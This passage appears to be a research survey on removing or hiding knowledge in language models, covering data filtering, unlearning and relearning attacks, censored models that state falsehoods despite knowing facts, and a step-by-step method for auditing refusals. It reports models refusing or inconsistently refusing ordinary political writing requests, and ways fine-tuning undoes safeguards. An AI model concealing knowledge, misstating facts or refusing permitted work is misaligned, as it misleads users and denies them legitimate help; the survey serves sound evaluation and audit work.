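In the strongest version, the researchers discarded every document the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage, or about 34.5 million out of 410 million, and 9.36% in the final stage. A weaker version also used the word list alone in the main stage but added the classifier in the final stage, where the filter removed 4.96%. Even with the classifier in both stages, filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

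On a labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were target documents. Target documents made up about a third of that test set but are surely much rarer on the web, so most of the discarded text was probably harmless, just as most of a safety classifier's blocks are wrong when harmful requests are rare. Wrongly discarding a document matters less than wrongly blocking a request, because the model loses one page out of millions and no user is waiting for an answer.

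### What the filtered models lost

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that uses harmless questions as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, so the researchers used only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't guess from the answers alone. They also made a *cloze* version with 1,076 questions, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the others. Random guessing would score about 25% on either version.

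| Filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list in both stages of training | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier in the final stage only | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

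The filtered models did little better than guessing on the cloze questions, but on multiple choice they still scored 9 or 10 points above guessing, about half the unfiltered model's 18-point advantage. They could owe the remaining advantage to general skill at multiple-choice tests, or to biology that slipped through the filter. The unfiltered model wasn't very good at these questions either, so the filter had limited knowledge to remove.

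Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. One filtered model scored 1.8 points higher on average, but nearly all of that gain came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The gain probably reflects chance or a slightly different mix of training text, rather than a benefit of knowing less biology.

Next, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of papers on the subject. They compared these models with ones protected by *circuit breaking*, which further trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on a chosen subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this teaching as models with safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens, about 0.06% of what the models originally trained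 on, is not much in absolute terms. They expect that an attacker would find good text harder to get than computing power. The WMDP team reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

Training on unrelated text showed more clearly what was in the weights. When the researchers trained the models on Wikipedia text that wasn't about biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores didn't improve. The circuit-broken models could hardly have learned the answers from that text, so their weights must already have contained them.

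The researchers also added false biology papers to the training data, hoping that wrong information would be harder to correct than missing information. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and training on these papers often raised the biology scores.

### Closed book and open book

A filtered model can still use information given in its context. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of papers on the target subject and had a Claude model write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer from memory and that a layperson would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models took the test first closed-book, then open-book with the abstract in the context.

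When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. The filtered models lacked the knowledge but could use it when someone supplied it. The circuit-broken models did badly even with the answer in the context. None of the defences withstood further training combined with a supplied abstract.

Knowledge in the weights and evidence in the context can therefore vary independently:

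| | Evidence in the context | No evidence in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in the weights | The model can answer from either. Example: an unfiltered model with the abstract. | The model can answer from memory. Example: a knowledgeable model whose retrieval filter dropped the source. |
| No knowledge in the weights | The model can answer from the document. Example: a filtered model with an open search tool. | The model can only guess or admit that it doesn't know. Example: a filtered model without search. |

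A model whose training data was filtered to remove information about a virus can still describe the virus correctly if it finds a page about it with an unfiltered search tool. A model that learned this information in training can answer from memory, even if its search tool is filtered. If the operator switches off search, only the second model still has the information it needs to answer. The first model may also be worse at spotting errors in the page, because it has less background knowledge to check it against.

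The table assumes that the model can use the knowledge and the document it has, and is willing to answer. This assumption doesn't hold for a circuit-broken model, which can have both and still fail.

Given the open-book result, filtering is a weaker safeguard wherever the dangerous text is easy to find. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with such a search tool could read the page without the model. How much the model adds then depends on how hard the page is to understand and apply. Their test didn't measure this, because the questions were trivial for anyone who had the abstract.

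### Filtering words instead of whole documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is on the target subject. If it keeps the page, a model can learn from that paragraph. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2 learned some basic French even though OpenAI trained it on English documents with only occasional French phrases.

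They therefore filtered individual tokens. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. A small classifier labelled every token using the text on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. To get training examples for the classifier, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activations into more readable features, and found 600 features related to medicine in one of Google's open models.

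The study tested two ways of using the labels. *Loss masking* lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. *Removal* also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much training computation the filter had wasted, as far as medicine was concerned:

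slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, token removal gave a 'slowdown' of more than 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. This means the model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The models in the study span only about two orders of magnitude in computation, so that unfiltered model is probably smaller than any the researchers trained, and the 7,000 is best read as an estimate from a trend line.

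The exam results don't depend on that estimate. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US licensing exam, the filtered models scored about as well as someone guessing. They did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. A judge model rated the token-filtered models' free-text answers to everyday health questions correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Some answers were fluent but completely wrong, such as one stating that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

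A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may not say so, but it can learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suspect that token removal makes the task easier because the model only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. An auditor therefore can't take a refusal as evidence that the model has knowledge it is withholding.

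Token filtering depends on accurate labels. When the researchers deliberately flipped some of them, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold to remove more text, but the model then does worse on everything.

### Confining knowledge to weights that the developer deletes

Another approach lets the model learn the subject, but in weights that the developer can find again. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) presents a method for this. It builds on *gradient routing*, an earlier technique that controls which weights each piece of training text can change.

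Before training, the developer splits the weights into a small group for the target subject, θ_target, and all the rest, θ_keep. Training then treats each text according to its label:

- Text that a classifier has labelled as the target subject runs through the whole model but changes only θ_target.
- Text that is clearly about something else runs with θ_target switched off, so that θ_keep learns to work alone.
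- Text without a confident label runs normally and can change both groups.

When training ends, the developer sets θ_target to zero. The rest of the model keeps working because it has had practice without those weights.

The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the training tokens. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another) and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. They compared this method with two data filters. One removed only biology articles, and the stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any level of general knowledge, the new method left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also slowed the learning of everything else, which was equivalent to wasting about 5% or 6% of the training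 computation.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missed labels. Once θ_target has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the subject mostly changes those weights too, whereas a model trained on filtered data learns in full from any text the filter missed. In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model retained about as much Spanish as it would have learned from ordinary training on 965,000 tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled total.

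The new method slowed relearning about as much as filtering did. The Wikipedia model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 further training steps to regain an unfiltered model's knowledge of biology, while the mildly filtered model needed 325 and a model that had undergone unlearning needed 50. Some of the new method's resistance may come from its slightly weaker general ability, because later in retraining it resisted relearning no better than a mildly filtered model of equal general ability. Shilov and colleagues did not test how their models use supplied documents, but they expect them to do so as filtered models do.

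The developer can also keep the special weights instead of deleting them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes models with a shared core and a separate small module for each sensitive subject. The operator chooses which modules to switch on for each request. This makes the limit a form of inference-time mediation, like a LoRA add-on that a server attaches for one request. If the developer deletes a module before publishing the weights, the limit becomes a model-level one.

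### Unlearning in a finished model

Most developers who want to remove knowledge already have a trained model. The surest method would be to train it again without the unwanted text, but as *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) notes, that costs too much for models with billions of weights. Researchers therefore look for cheaper changes to the existing weights. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), most methods train the model further on the very text it should forget, often by *gradient ascent*. Ordinary training moves the weights so as to reduce the prediction error L on a text:

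θ ← θ − η∇L

Here ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η (eta) sets the size of the step. Gradient ascent replaces the minus sign with a plus, so the model gets worse at predicting that text. A second objective usually protects the model's performance on other text.

RMU, the unlearning method that both Shilov and colleagues and Rathi and Radford used for comparison, pushes the model's activations for the unwanted subject towards a random vector while holding the others in place. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the RMU model began with a much higher error on medical text than the filtered models, but its error fell steeply almost as soon as further training began. The filtered models relearned the material gradually. The RMU model's faster recovery suggests that it had not lost the knowledge.

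Studies disagree about how many more tokens a model needs to relearn knowledge after filtering than after unlearning. In the Wikipedia experiment, relearning took 13 million tokens of biology after unlearning and 85 to 92 million after filtering, about seven times as many. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, relearning took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after token removal. O'Brien and colleagues found a gap of more than ten times between document filtering and circuit breaking. The studies differ in subject, model size and definition of success, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

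The timing of unlearning may matter as much as the method. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering of the training text with gradient ascent at intervals throughout pretraining. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Gradient ascent is an old and simple unlearning technique, so the improvement probably comes from suppressing the subject before later training builds on it.

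After unlearning, the circuit-broken models couldn't use an abstract in their context, even though their weights still held much of the knowledge. An auditor who tested one of these models with and without documents would see it fail both times and might conclude that it understood nothing about the subject.

### Refusing or misstating what the model knows

A model can be trained to refuse, with examples or rewards, without losing any facts. Cyberey and Evans (2025) note in *Steering the CensorShip* that people call such training safety or censorship depending on whether they approve of the restriction, though the technical aim is the same. Refusals often open with stock phrases, but these don't reliably identify a refusal, because a model sometimes begins with a refusal or a disclaimer and then answers anyway.

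A model can also give a false answer when it knows the correct one. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models from Chinese developers. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, these models often refuse, change the subject or state falsehoods. Occasionally, the same model answers the same question correctly.

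The researchers began with 960 questions on 12 such topics. They selected the 100 that Qwen3-32B, one of the models, answered least accurately, and kept 90 for the final test. To establish the correct answers, they collected facts that came up repeatedly in replies from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model that discusses these topics freely. They then had a Google model check the facts. This produced more than 1,500 facts.

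A smaller Qwen3 model gave 26% of these facts across ten ordinary replies to each question. After further training on examples of honesty unrelated to the topics, it gave 73%. The new examples didn't contain the facts, so the model must already have learned them. A separate test also suggests that Qwen3 had the relevant knowledge. When the researchers presented Qwen3's own answers as another model's and asked it to judge them, it identified the false ones almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did.

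The researchers deliberately chose questions that produce falsehoods, so the percentages don't describe how these models usually behave. No method removed all the false answers, and the facts the models never stated may be missing from the weights or just harder to elicit. It's also unclear how much of this behaviour the developers intended. The researchers describe the models as trained to censor, which is likely, but a model trained on both official and independent accounts of an event might favour the official one without being trained to censor.

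Even so, the study is good evidence that a model can give a false answer even when it has the correct information. Qwen3 often had it, unlike the model that classed bone cysts as bacteria. Some of the models whose replies Noels and colleagues counted as hallucinations may also have had the right facts.

Supplying a document may not help when the model already has the information, because its trained tendency to refuse or misstate still applies to the subject. Casademunt and colleagues didn't test this.

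### From small models to frontier systems

Studies of concealed knowledge have tested larger models than studies of removed knowledge. Casademunt and colleagues repeated part of their test on DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. All three scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty in ordinary replies, and much higher when the researchers drew the facts out. The filtering experiments used models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the Wikipedia experiment went up to 254 million.

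It isn't clear whether filtering works better or worse in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that its effect grew with model size, and in the Spanish experiment larger models retained less from unlabelled text. But larger models also learn more from fewer examples, and Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable one might learn a dangerous skill from the few texts the filter misses, which would reverse the trend. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as unresolved, along with whether a model could work out the missing knowledge from harmless text that any filter would approve.

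Localisation has been tried on larger models, but for a different purpose. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, compared with at most 5 billion in earlier work. Its method adds new weights to a pretrained model and uses them to isolate unwanted behaviour learned in later training. The paper doesn't show that a developer could confine all knowledge of biology to one part of a model that size.

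The tests are another weak point. A multiple-choice score shows whether a model recognises a fact, which is much easier than carrying out a laboratory procedure. Shilov and colleagues used models too small for even that kind of test, so they measured only how well the models predicted text. These measures are reasonable for finding out whether a model has the knowledge, but they provide little evidence of how much harm a filter would prevent.

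The results of filtering out facts also don't apply to behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests can arise from almost any text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

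The open-book result seems the likeliest to hold for frontier systems, since using a supplied document is something larger models generally do better.

Specialised biology models train on genetic or protein sequences rather than ordinary text. Two of them already rely on filtered training data, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. Whether the findings from language models apply to these biology models is still an open question.

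Developers of general models disclose much less. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025, several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is somewhat more specific, stating that the model's developers filtered out sexual content and personal data and plan to add filters for individual harms. Without that kind of detail, someone who finds a gap in a model's knowledge of biology can't look up whether the developer created it deliberately.

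## Finding out which layer limited an answer

An auditor who finds a gap in an assistant's answers can rarely look up the cause, but can often narrow it down by changing one thing at a time. The seven steps below start with the easiest. They require only harmless public subjects, such as product recalls, and settings that the provider documents.

### Save the complete response

Before changing anything, the auditor should record the exact question, the date, the language, the settings, the model version and every field returned with the reply, including any list of sources. In an app, a screen recording is safer than a copy of the final text, because the app may remove words after showing them.

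These records sometimes show directly which layer limited the answer. An error that cites a content policy shows that a check stopped the request, and a field naming another model shows that the system fell back to that model. An ordinary timeout, though, is not evidence of a filter. Error labels can also mislead. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, often refuses requests to its API (the interface that other programs use) with error code 400 and the message "Content Exists Risk". According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), the API labels this error an "invalid request" even when the request is correctly formatted. A tester whose software discards invalid requests would lose the clearest evidence of a filter.

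The records also help show whether a test measured the model alone or the model together with its safeguards. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 model gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini. But a safeguard rejected 44.8% of the inputs meant for o3-mini, apparently before they reached the model, so the safeguard accounts for part of o3-mini's good result.

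If there is no error, the wording of a refusal is a weaker clue. In their April 2025 study of how 14 models describe political figures, Noels and colleagues divided refusals by form:

- An *error refusal* is a moderation error that arrives in place of a reply.
- A *canned refusal* is a text that comes back word for word in at least a set number of responses.
- A *generated refusal* is any other reply that a separate language model judges to be a refusal.

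Only DeepSeek and Google's Gemini returned errors. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT gave canned refusals, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely did. All the models also wrote some refusals of their own.

Noels and colleagues assume that both errors and canned texts come from filters. This is safe for errors but less so for canned texts, because a small amount of training can also teach a model a fixed sentence. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on 1,000 reasoning examples, plus ten questions about Taiwan that all had the same refusal as their answer. The model then failed to answer 98.5% of new questions about Taiwan, even though it had no filter.

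Anyone classifying generated refusals needs to read them one by one. When Noels and colleagues asked Gemini about Michael Collins, it replied that two prominent people have that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. The judging model counted this as a refusal. In other replies, the model said it didn't know the person, which may have been true.

A reply with no error and no refusal rules out only an outright block or refusal.

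### Repeat the question

Because of random sampling, a model can refuse a question once and answer it a minute later. If it refuses 30% of the time, there is a 70% chance of seeing no refusal in one attempt and about a 3% chance of seeing none in ten. Ten refusals in ten attempts don't prove that the model always refuses, since a model that refuses 75% of the time would produce that result about one time in 18.

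Each repeat should be a new conversation, because earlier messages are part of the context. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, shuffling the order each time. They also mention that a provider may suspend an account after repeated blocked questions, so a long series of repeats could change what the auditor is trying to measure.

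Asking the same question several times can rule out a one-off accident, but it gives little evidence of which layer limited the answer. A consistent refusal could come from a word list, which blocks the same question every time, or from a model with a strong trained tendency to refuse. Varying results could still come from a filter on the answer, because the model writes a different draft each time and the filter may block only some of them.

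### Add matched neutral questions

A neutral question should match the original in everything except the suspected subject. For the dehumidifier recall, the auditor could use the same words to ask about a kettle that another maker recalled in the same week. If the assistant misses both recalls, the cause is probably general. It may not have searched, or it may decline all questions about product safety. If it misses only the dehumidifier recall, the cause is specific to that product or its maker. It could still be a domain filter, a search engine that ranks the notice too low, or a rule about the company's name.

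Without such a comparison, a tester can easily blame the wrong feature of a question for a refusal. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing collection of 1,156 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them, and many of the questions turned out to be unsafe in any country. A tester who had tried them only on a Chinese model would probably have blamed politics for most of the refusals.

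A single neutral question isn't enough, since the kettle's notice may just be easier to find. Differences like this tend to even out over 20 or 30 pairs.

### Compare settings of the same model version

Some providers let developers switch a filter off or change its threshold. Suppose an auditor sends the same 200 questions about household products with such a filter on and with it off:

| | Refusal with filter off | Answer with filter off |
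|---|---|---|
| **Refusal with filter on** | 30 | 52 |
| **Answer with filter on** | 4 | 114 |

The refusal rate is 41% with the filter (82 of 200) and 17% without it (34 of 200), a difference of 24 percentage points. The 144 questions with the same outcome both times cancel out, so the difference depends only on the 56 that changed:

(52 − 4) / 200 = 24%

Four questions drew a refusal only with the filter off. Removing a filter shouldn't cause refusals, so the likely reason is random sampling, which presumably also accounts for a few of the 52.

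A paired test checks whether chance could explain the whole difference. The usual one is McNemar's test, which Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, uses to compare a model's answers in Chinese and English. Write b for the number of questions that changed in one direction and c for the number that changed in the other:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (52 − 4)² / (52 + 4) ≈ 41

If the filter had no effect, the questions that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, so b and c would both be near 28. The result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time and reach 41 less than once in a billion tests. Allowing for sampling error, the true difference is probably between about 17 and 31 points. The test compares each question with itself, so it doesn't matter that some questions are more likely than others to be refused.

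But the test doesn't show that the filter caused the difference. If the provider updated the model between the two runs, the new version might refuse more often and produce the same table. If the filtered channel also had a system prompt that discouraged advice on product safety, the model may have written many of the 52 refusals itself. A different temperature could change the refusal rate too. The 24 points measure the filter's effect only if the model version, instructions and sampling settings are the same in both runs. To guard against unannounced changes, the auditor can send each question through both channels close together in time and in random order. Sending the questions through one channel twice also shows how many answers change by chance.

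The 30 questions refused both times show that something besides the filter can stop an answer, but the filter may have blocked them too.

Noels and colleagues' results for Gemini show how a change of model version can make the effect of filters harder to isolate. One row of results is for Gemini with nearly all its safety filters off, and another, labelled "Gemini (UI)", is for Gemini with the filters at their default setting. The second row has many more refusals, which the researchers attribute to the filters. However, their list of models gives the variant as Gemini Exp 1114 for the first row and Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 for the second, so the model changed along with the filters. The second row also has many more error messages, which is still good evidence that filters were acting, but it is less clear how many of those questions Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 would have answered with its filters off.

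The number of questions also matters. Ko tested 17 models with ten questions about Taiwan's political status. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and one in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, takes results like this as a sign that Chinese developers deliberately aim official narratives at foreign readers. Four changed answers would be too few to support this even if they all changed in the same direction, because four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

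Comparing an app with an API is harder to interpret than comparing two settings of a filter, because the app may have a different system prompt, a search tool, its own output checks or a different model. If both use the same model version, a difference between their answers shows that something outside the weights affects the answer, but doesn't identify what. Identical refusals don't prove that the weights are responsible, because the provider may run the same filter on both.

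### Compare search on and off

For this step the auditor needs an older fact, from well before the model's knowledge cutoff, and a newer one from after it.

If the assistant states the older fact with search off but not with search on, the model can recall the fact and doesn't refuse to state it. The failure comes from using search, perhaps because the results are poor or the system prompt allows the model to use only its sources. If the assistant states the fact only with search on, a general block on the subject is unlikely, and the model probably never learned the fact or can't recall it reliably. If the assistant doesn't state the fact in either case, this step rules out almost nothing.

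The model is expected to fail on the newer fact with search off, so only the result with search on is informative. A correct answer shows that the evidence reached the model. A failure could come from any stage of retrieval, or the model may not have used the evidence, and the auditor needs a record of the search to narrow down the cause.

Switching search on changes the evidence the model has and usually adds instructions about how to search and cite. A retrieved page can also trigger a block, as the forum thread about arson did in the earlier example.

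### Supply a known public document

If the search fails, the auditor can put the document directly into the conversation instead. The document should be public and harmless, and should contain a fact that is easy to check, such as the serial numbers in the dehumidifier recall.

If the assistant reports the serial numbers correctly, it can read the notice and doesn't refuse to discuss it, and no output check blocked the answer. The original failure must have happened before the notice reached the model. Either no search ran, the search missed the notice, or a filter removed it, and the operator's logs are needed to tell which.

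If the assistant refuses, missing evidence can't be the reason, since the notice was in the question. The remaining possibilities are a check on the input, a check on the output and a trained tendency to refuse. If the assistant tries to answer but gets the numbers wrong, it may have misread the notice. Some methods of unlearning also leave a model unable to use a document on the subject, as happened with the circuit-broken models. Testing the assistant on a notice of about the same length on a neutral subject helps distinguish these two causes. If it misreads that one too, it is probably bad at reading such documents.

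When a supplied document contains the serial numbers, an assistant's ability to repeat them doesn't show whether they were already in the model's weights.

### Test the open weights

When a developer has published a model's weights, an auditor can run the model on a refused question without the developer's app, search tool or filters. If the model still refuses, its weights are enough to cause the refusal. If it answers, something else in the deployed system probably caused the original refusal, provided that the system runs the same version of the model with the same instructions.

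That condition is hard to meet with large models, which need more computing power than most auditors have. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, and Naseh and colleagues tested it through Microsoft's Azure service. A cloud host can add its own filters, so the auditor has to check that they are off. Some much smaller models have "R1" in their names, but they are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, so testing one of them doesn't test R1's own weights.

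A refusal or false answer from a model run from downloaded weights does not show whether it has learned the fact, because open-weight models can conceal facts they have learned.

### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek offers R1 through an app and an API and also publishes its weights, so outsiders can apply most of these steps to it. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, and the auditor can read that too.

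Some restrictions clearly come from the service rather than the model. DeepSeek's app has shown users part of an answer and then deleted it. The model evidently generated that text, and because a model can only produce text, other software must have removed it from the screen. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper on the model, confirms that the official service adds a risk control system outside the model, and reports safety results with and without it.

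Two audits in 2025 examined the model's answers, and their results look very different:

| | Naseh and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10,030 that R1 had already failed to answer properly, and 2,880 new ones in 96 categories | 646 topics from articles censored in China, and 20 neutral topics |
| Language | English, with some translations | Chinese |
| What counted as suppression | A refusal, or a stock statement in favour of China, usually with no reasoning | An error or blank reply, or an answer containing none of the topic's keywords |
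| Main result | Over 90% suppressed in 86 of the 96 categories | 12 topics with an error or blank reply, and 72 with an off-topic answer |

Naseh and colleagues kept the 10,030 questions because R1 suppressed them, so a refusal rate can't be calculated from those questions. The rates come from the 2,880 new questions, 30 in each category. In 66 categories, R1 suppressed all 30 questions. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation.

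Outright refusals made up only 2.7% of the suppressed answers in the larger set. In the rest, R1 recited an official position, for instance that Taiwan has always belonged to China. The researchers report that this behaviour persists when R1 runs on private computers, outside DeepSeek's service, which is the strongest evidence that the weights are responsible. When they translated the questions, the suppression rate was almost 100% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi, so an audit in one language can be a poor guide to what speakers of another will see.

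*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) reports tests of DeepSeek's official API from February and March 2025. Four topics produced the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight produced a blank reply, together 1.9% of the topics tested. For another 72, about 11%, R1's written reasoning contained the topic's keywords but its answer contained none of them.

The difference between 11% and over 90% comes largely from how the studies define suppression. Naseh and colleagues count a statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China as suppression, but it would pass Qiu and colleagues' keyword test because it contains the word "Taiwan". The earlier audit's main results come from the full R1, and the smaller distilled models suppressed at most 0.3% of the same questions. This contradicts Qiu and colleagues' explanation that the earlier audit had tested the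 distilled models.

Qiu and colleagues tested only 20 neutral topics, none of them about China. None triggered an error or an off-topic answer, but there would be about a one-in-ten chance of that result even if the true rate were 11%. Without neutral topics about China, the comparison also can't show whether R1 avoids sensitive topics in particular or handles all Chinese topics differently. There was a statistically significant difference between sensitive and neutral topics in how many keywords from the reasoning also appeared in the answer.

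The off-topic answers are the hardest to attribute to a layer. Qiu and colleagues treat them as a sign of covert filtering, and the service may have replaced the answer after R1 had finished reasoning. Training could also have taught R1 to reason about a topic and then avoid it in the answer. To investigate, they gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and compared V3's answer with R1's. But V3 is a different model and may well write a different answer from the same reasoning. Running the same 646 topics on downloaded R1 weights would be a better test.

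The evidence so far suggests the following division:

| Observation | Most likely location | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An answer disappears from the app | Application | Which rule triggered the deletion |
| The API returns "Content Exists Risk" | Software around the model | Whether the model would also have refused |
| The API returns a blank reply | Probably software around the model | It could be a technical fault |
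| R1 recites an official position or a fixed refusal | Weights | How much comes from the training text and how much from deliberate training |
| R1 reasons about the topic but answers off topic | Unknown | The service may have replaced the answer, or R1 may have avoided the topic |

### Do newer DeepSeek models behave the same way?

Naseh and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3, which came out a month before R1, their 10,030 questions, and it suppressed 13.4% of them. That is far below R1's rate, but the set contains only questions that R1 failed, so almost any other model would do better.

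The best evidence on later DeepSeek models is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked R1-0528 (a May 2025 update) and the later V3.2 for protest flyers and satirical poems. It ran both models on a commercial cloud service with the host's optional filters off. R1-0528 refused 30% of requests about five countries that punish criticism of the authorities and 4% of requests about five places that don't. V3.2 refused 35% and 7%, respectively. These refusals probably come from the weights, since the test didn't use DeepSeek's own app or API.

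Other tests gave similar results. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, found that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. A later NIST comparison measured R1-0528's agreement with party talking points at about 26% for questions in Chinese. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reproduces V3.2-Exp's reply to a question about civil liberties, in which the model called China's zero-COVID policy scientifically based and justified. This is a single answer, but it reads much like R1's stock statements.

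So the later versions still have restrictions that don't depend on DeepSeek's app. It isn't clear whether these are stronger or weaker than R1's, because the studies used different questions and counted different things. None of the studies tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Center evaluated in April 2026.

### When the layer is known but the reason isn't

Knowing which layer limited an answer doesn't explain why the limit exists. Pan and Xu looked for the reason by putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the questions and BaiChuan, the most restrictive model, refused about 60%, while no American model refused more than 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo,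 the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

Chinese regulations require companies to restrict political content, but Pan and Xu considered other explanations for the models' refusals. Chinese models might learn from different text, serve customers who want different things, or be less capable. If the language of the training text were the whole cause, the models should refuse much more in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so they weren't just reluctant or incapable in general.

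These checks make a general weakness unlikely, but they don't fully separate deliberate restriction from censored training text. Pan and Xu confirmed that the less sensitive topics were available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. A model trained on the censored web, with no further restrictions, would also do better on those topics, and its gaps could carry over into English. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. They tested the models through APIs, so some refusals may have come from filters rather than the weights.

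Text from one country can affect models built in another. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state-controlled media in training data and evidence that it can influence answers about China. Noels and colleagues cite earlier work in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but not in traditional Chinese. A Western developer would be unlikely to choose a restriction that depends on the script.

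The Oversight Board met the same difficulty with a wider range of models. In March 2026 it sent seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies, covering ten places and four leaders or institutions in each. It sent each request five times and obtained 13,524 responses. The other 476 requests failed for technical reasons, and the Board found no significant pattern in these failures. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for flyers and poems criticizing the authorities in the restrictive countries, and 14% of such requests about the permissive places.

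The Board had followed several of the steps above. It switched off the optional cloud filters, gave every model the same short system prompt and sent all requests from Australia, which was not one of the ten places. In both groups, the models refused 41% of requests for political opinions and over 90% of requests for content about violence. So they were more cautious about restrictive countries only when asked to write criticism.

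Refusal rates varied widely between models. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for criticism, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of those about restrictive countries and 16% of the others. The models' explanations didn't help show why they refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president in four of five attempts, once saying it couldn't write one for any political figure in any country. It then wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

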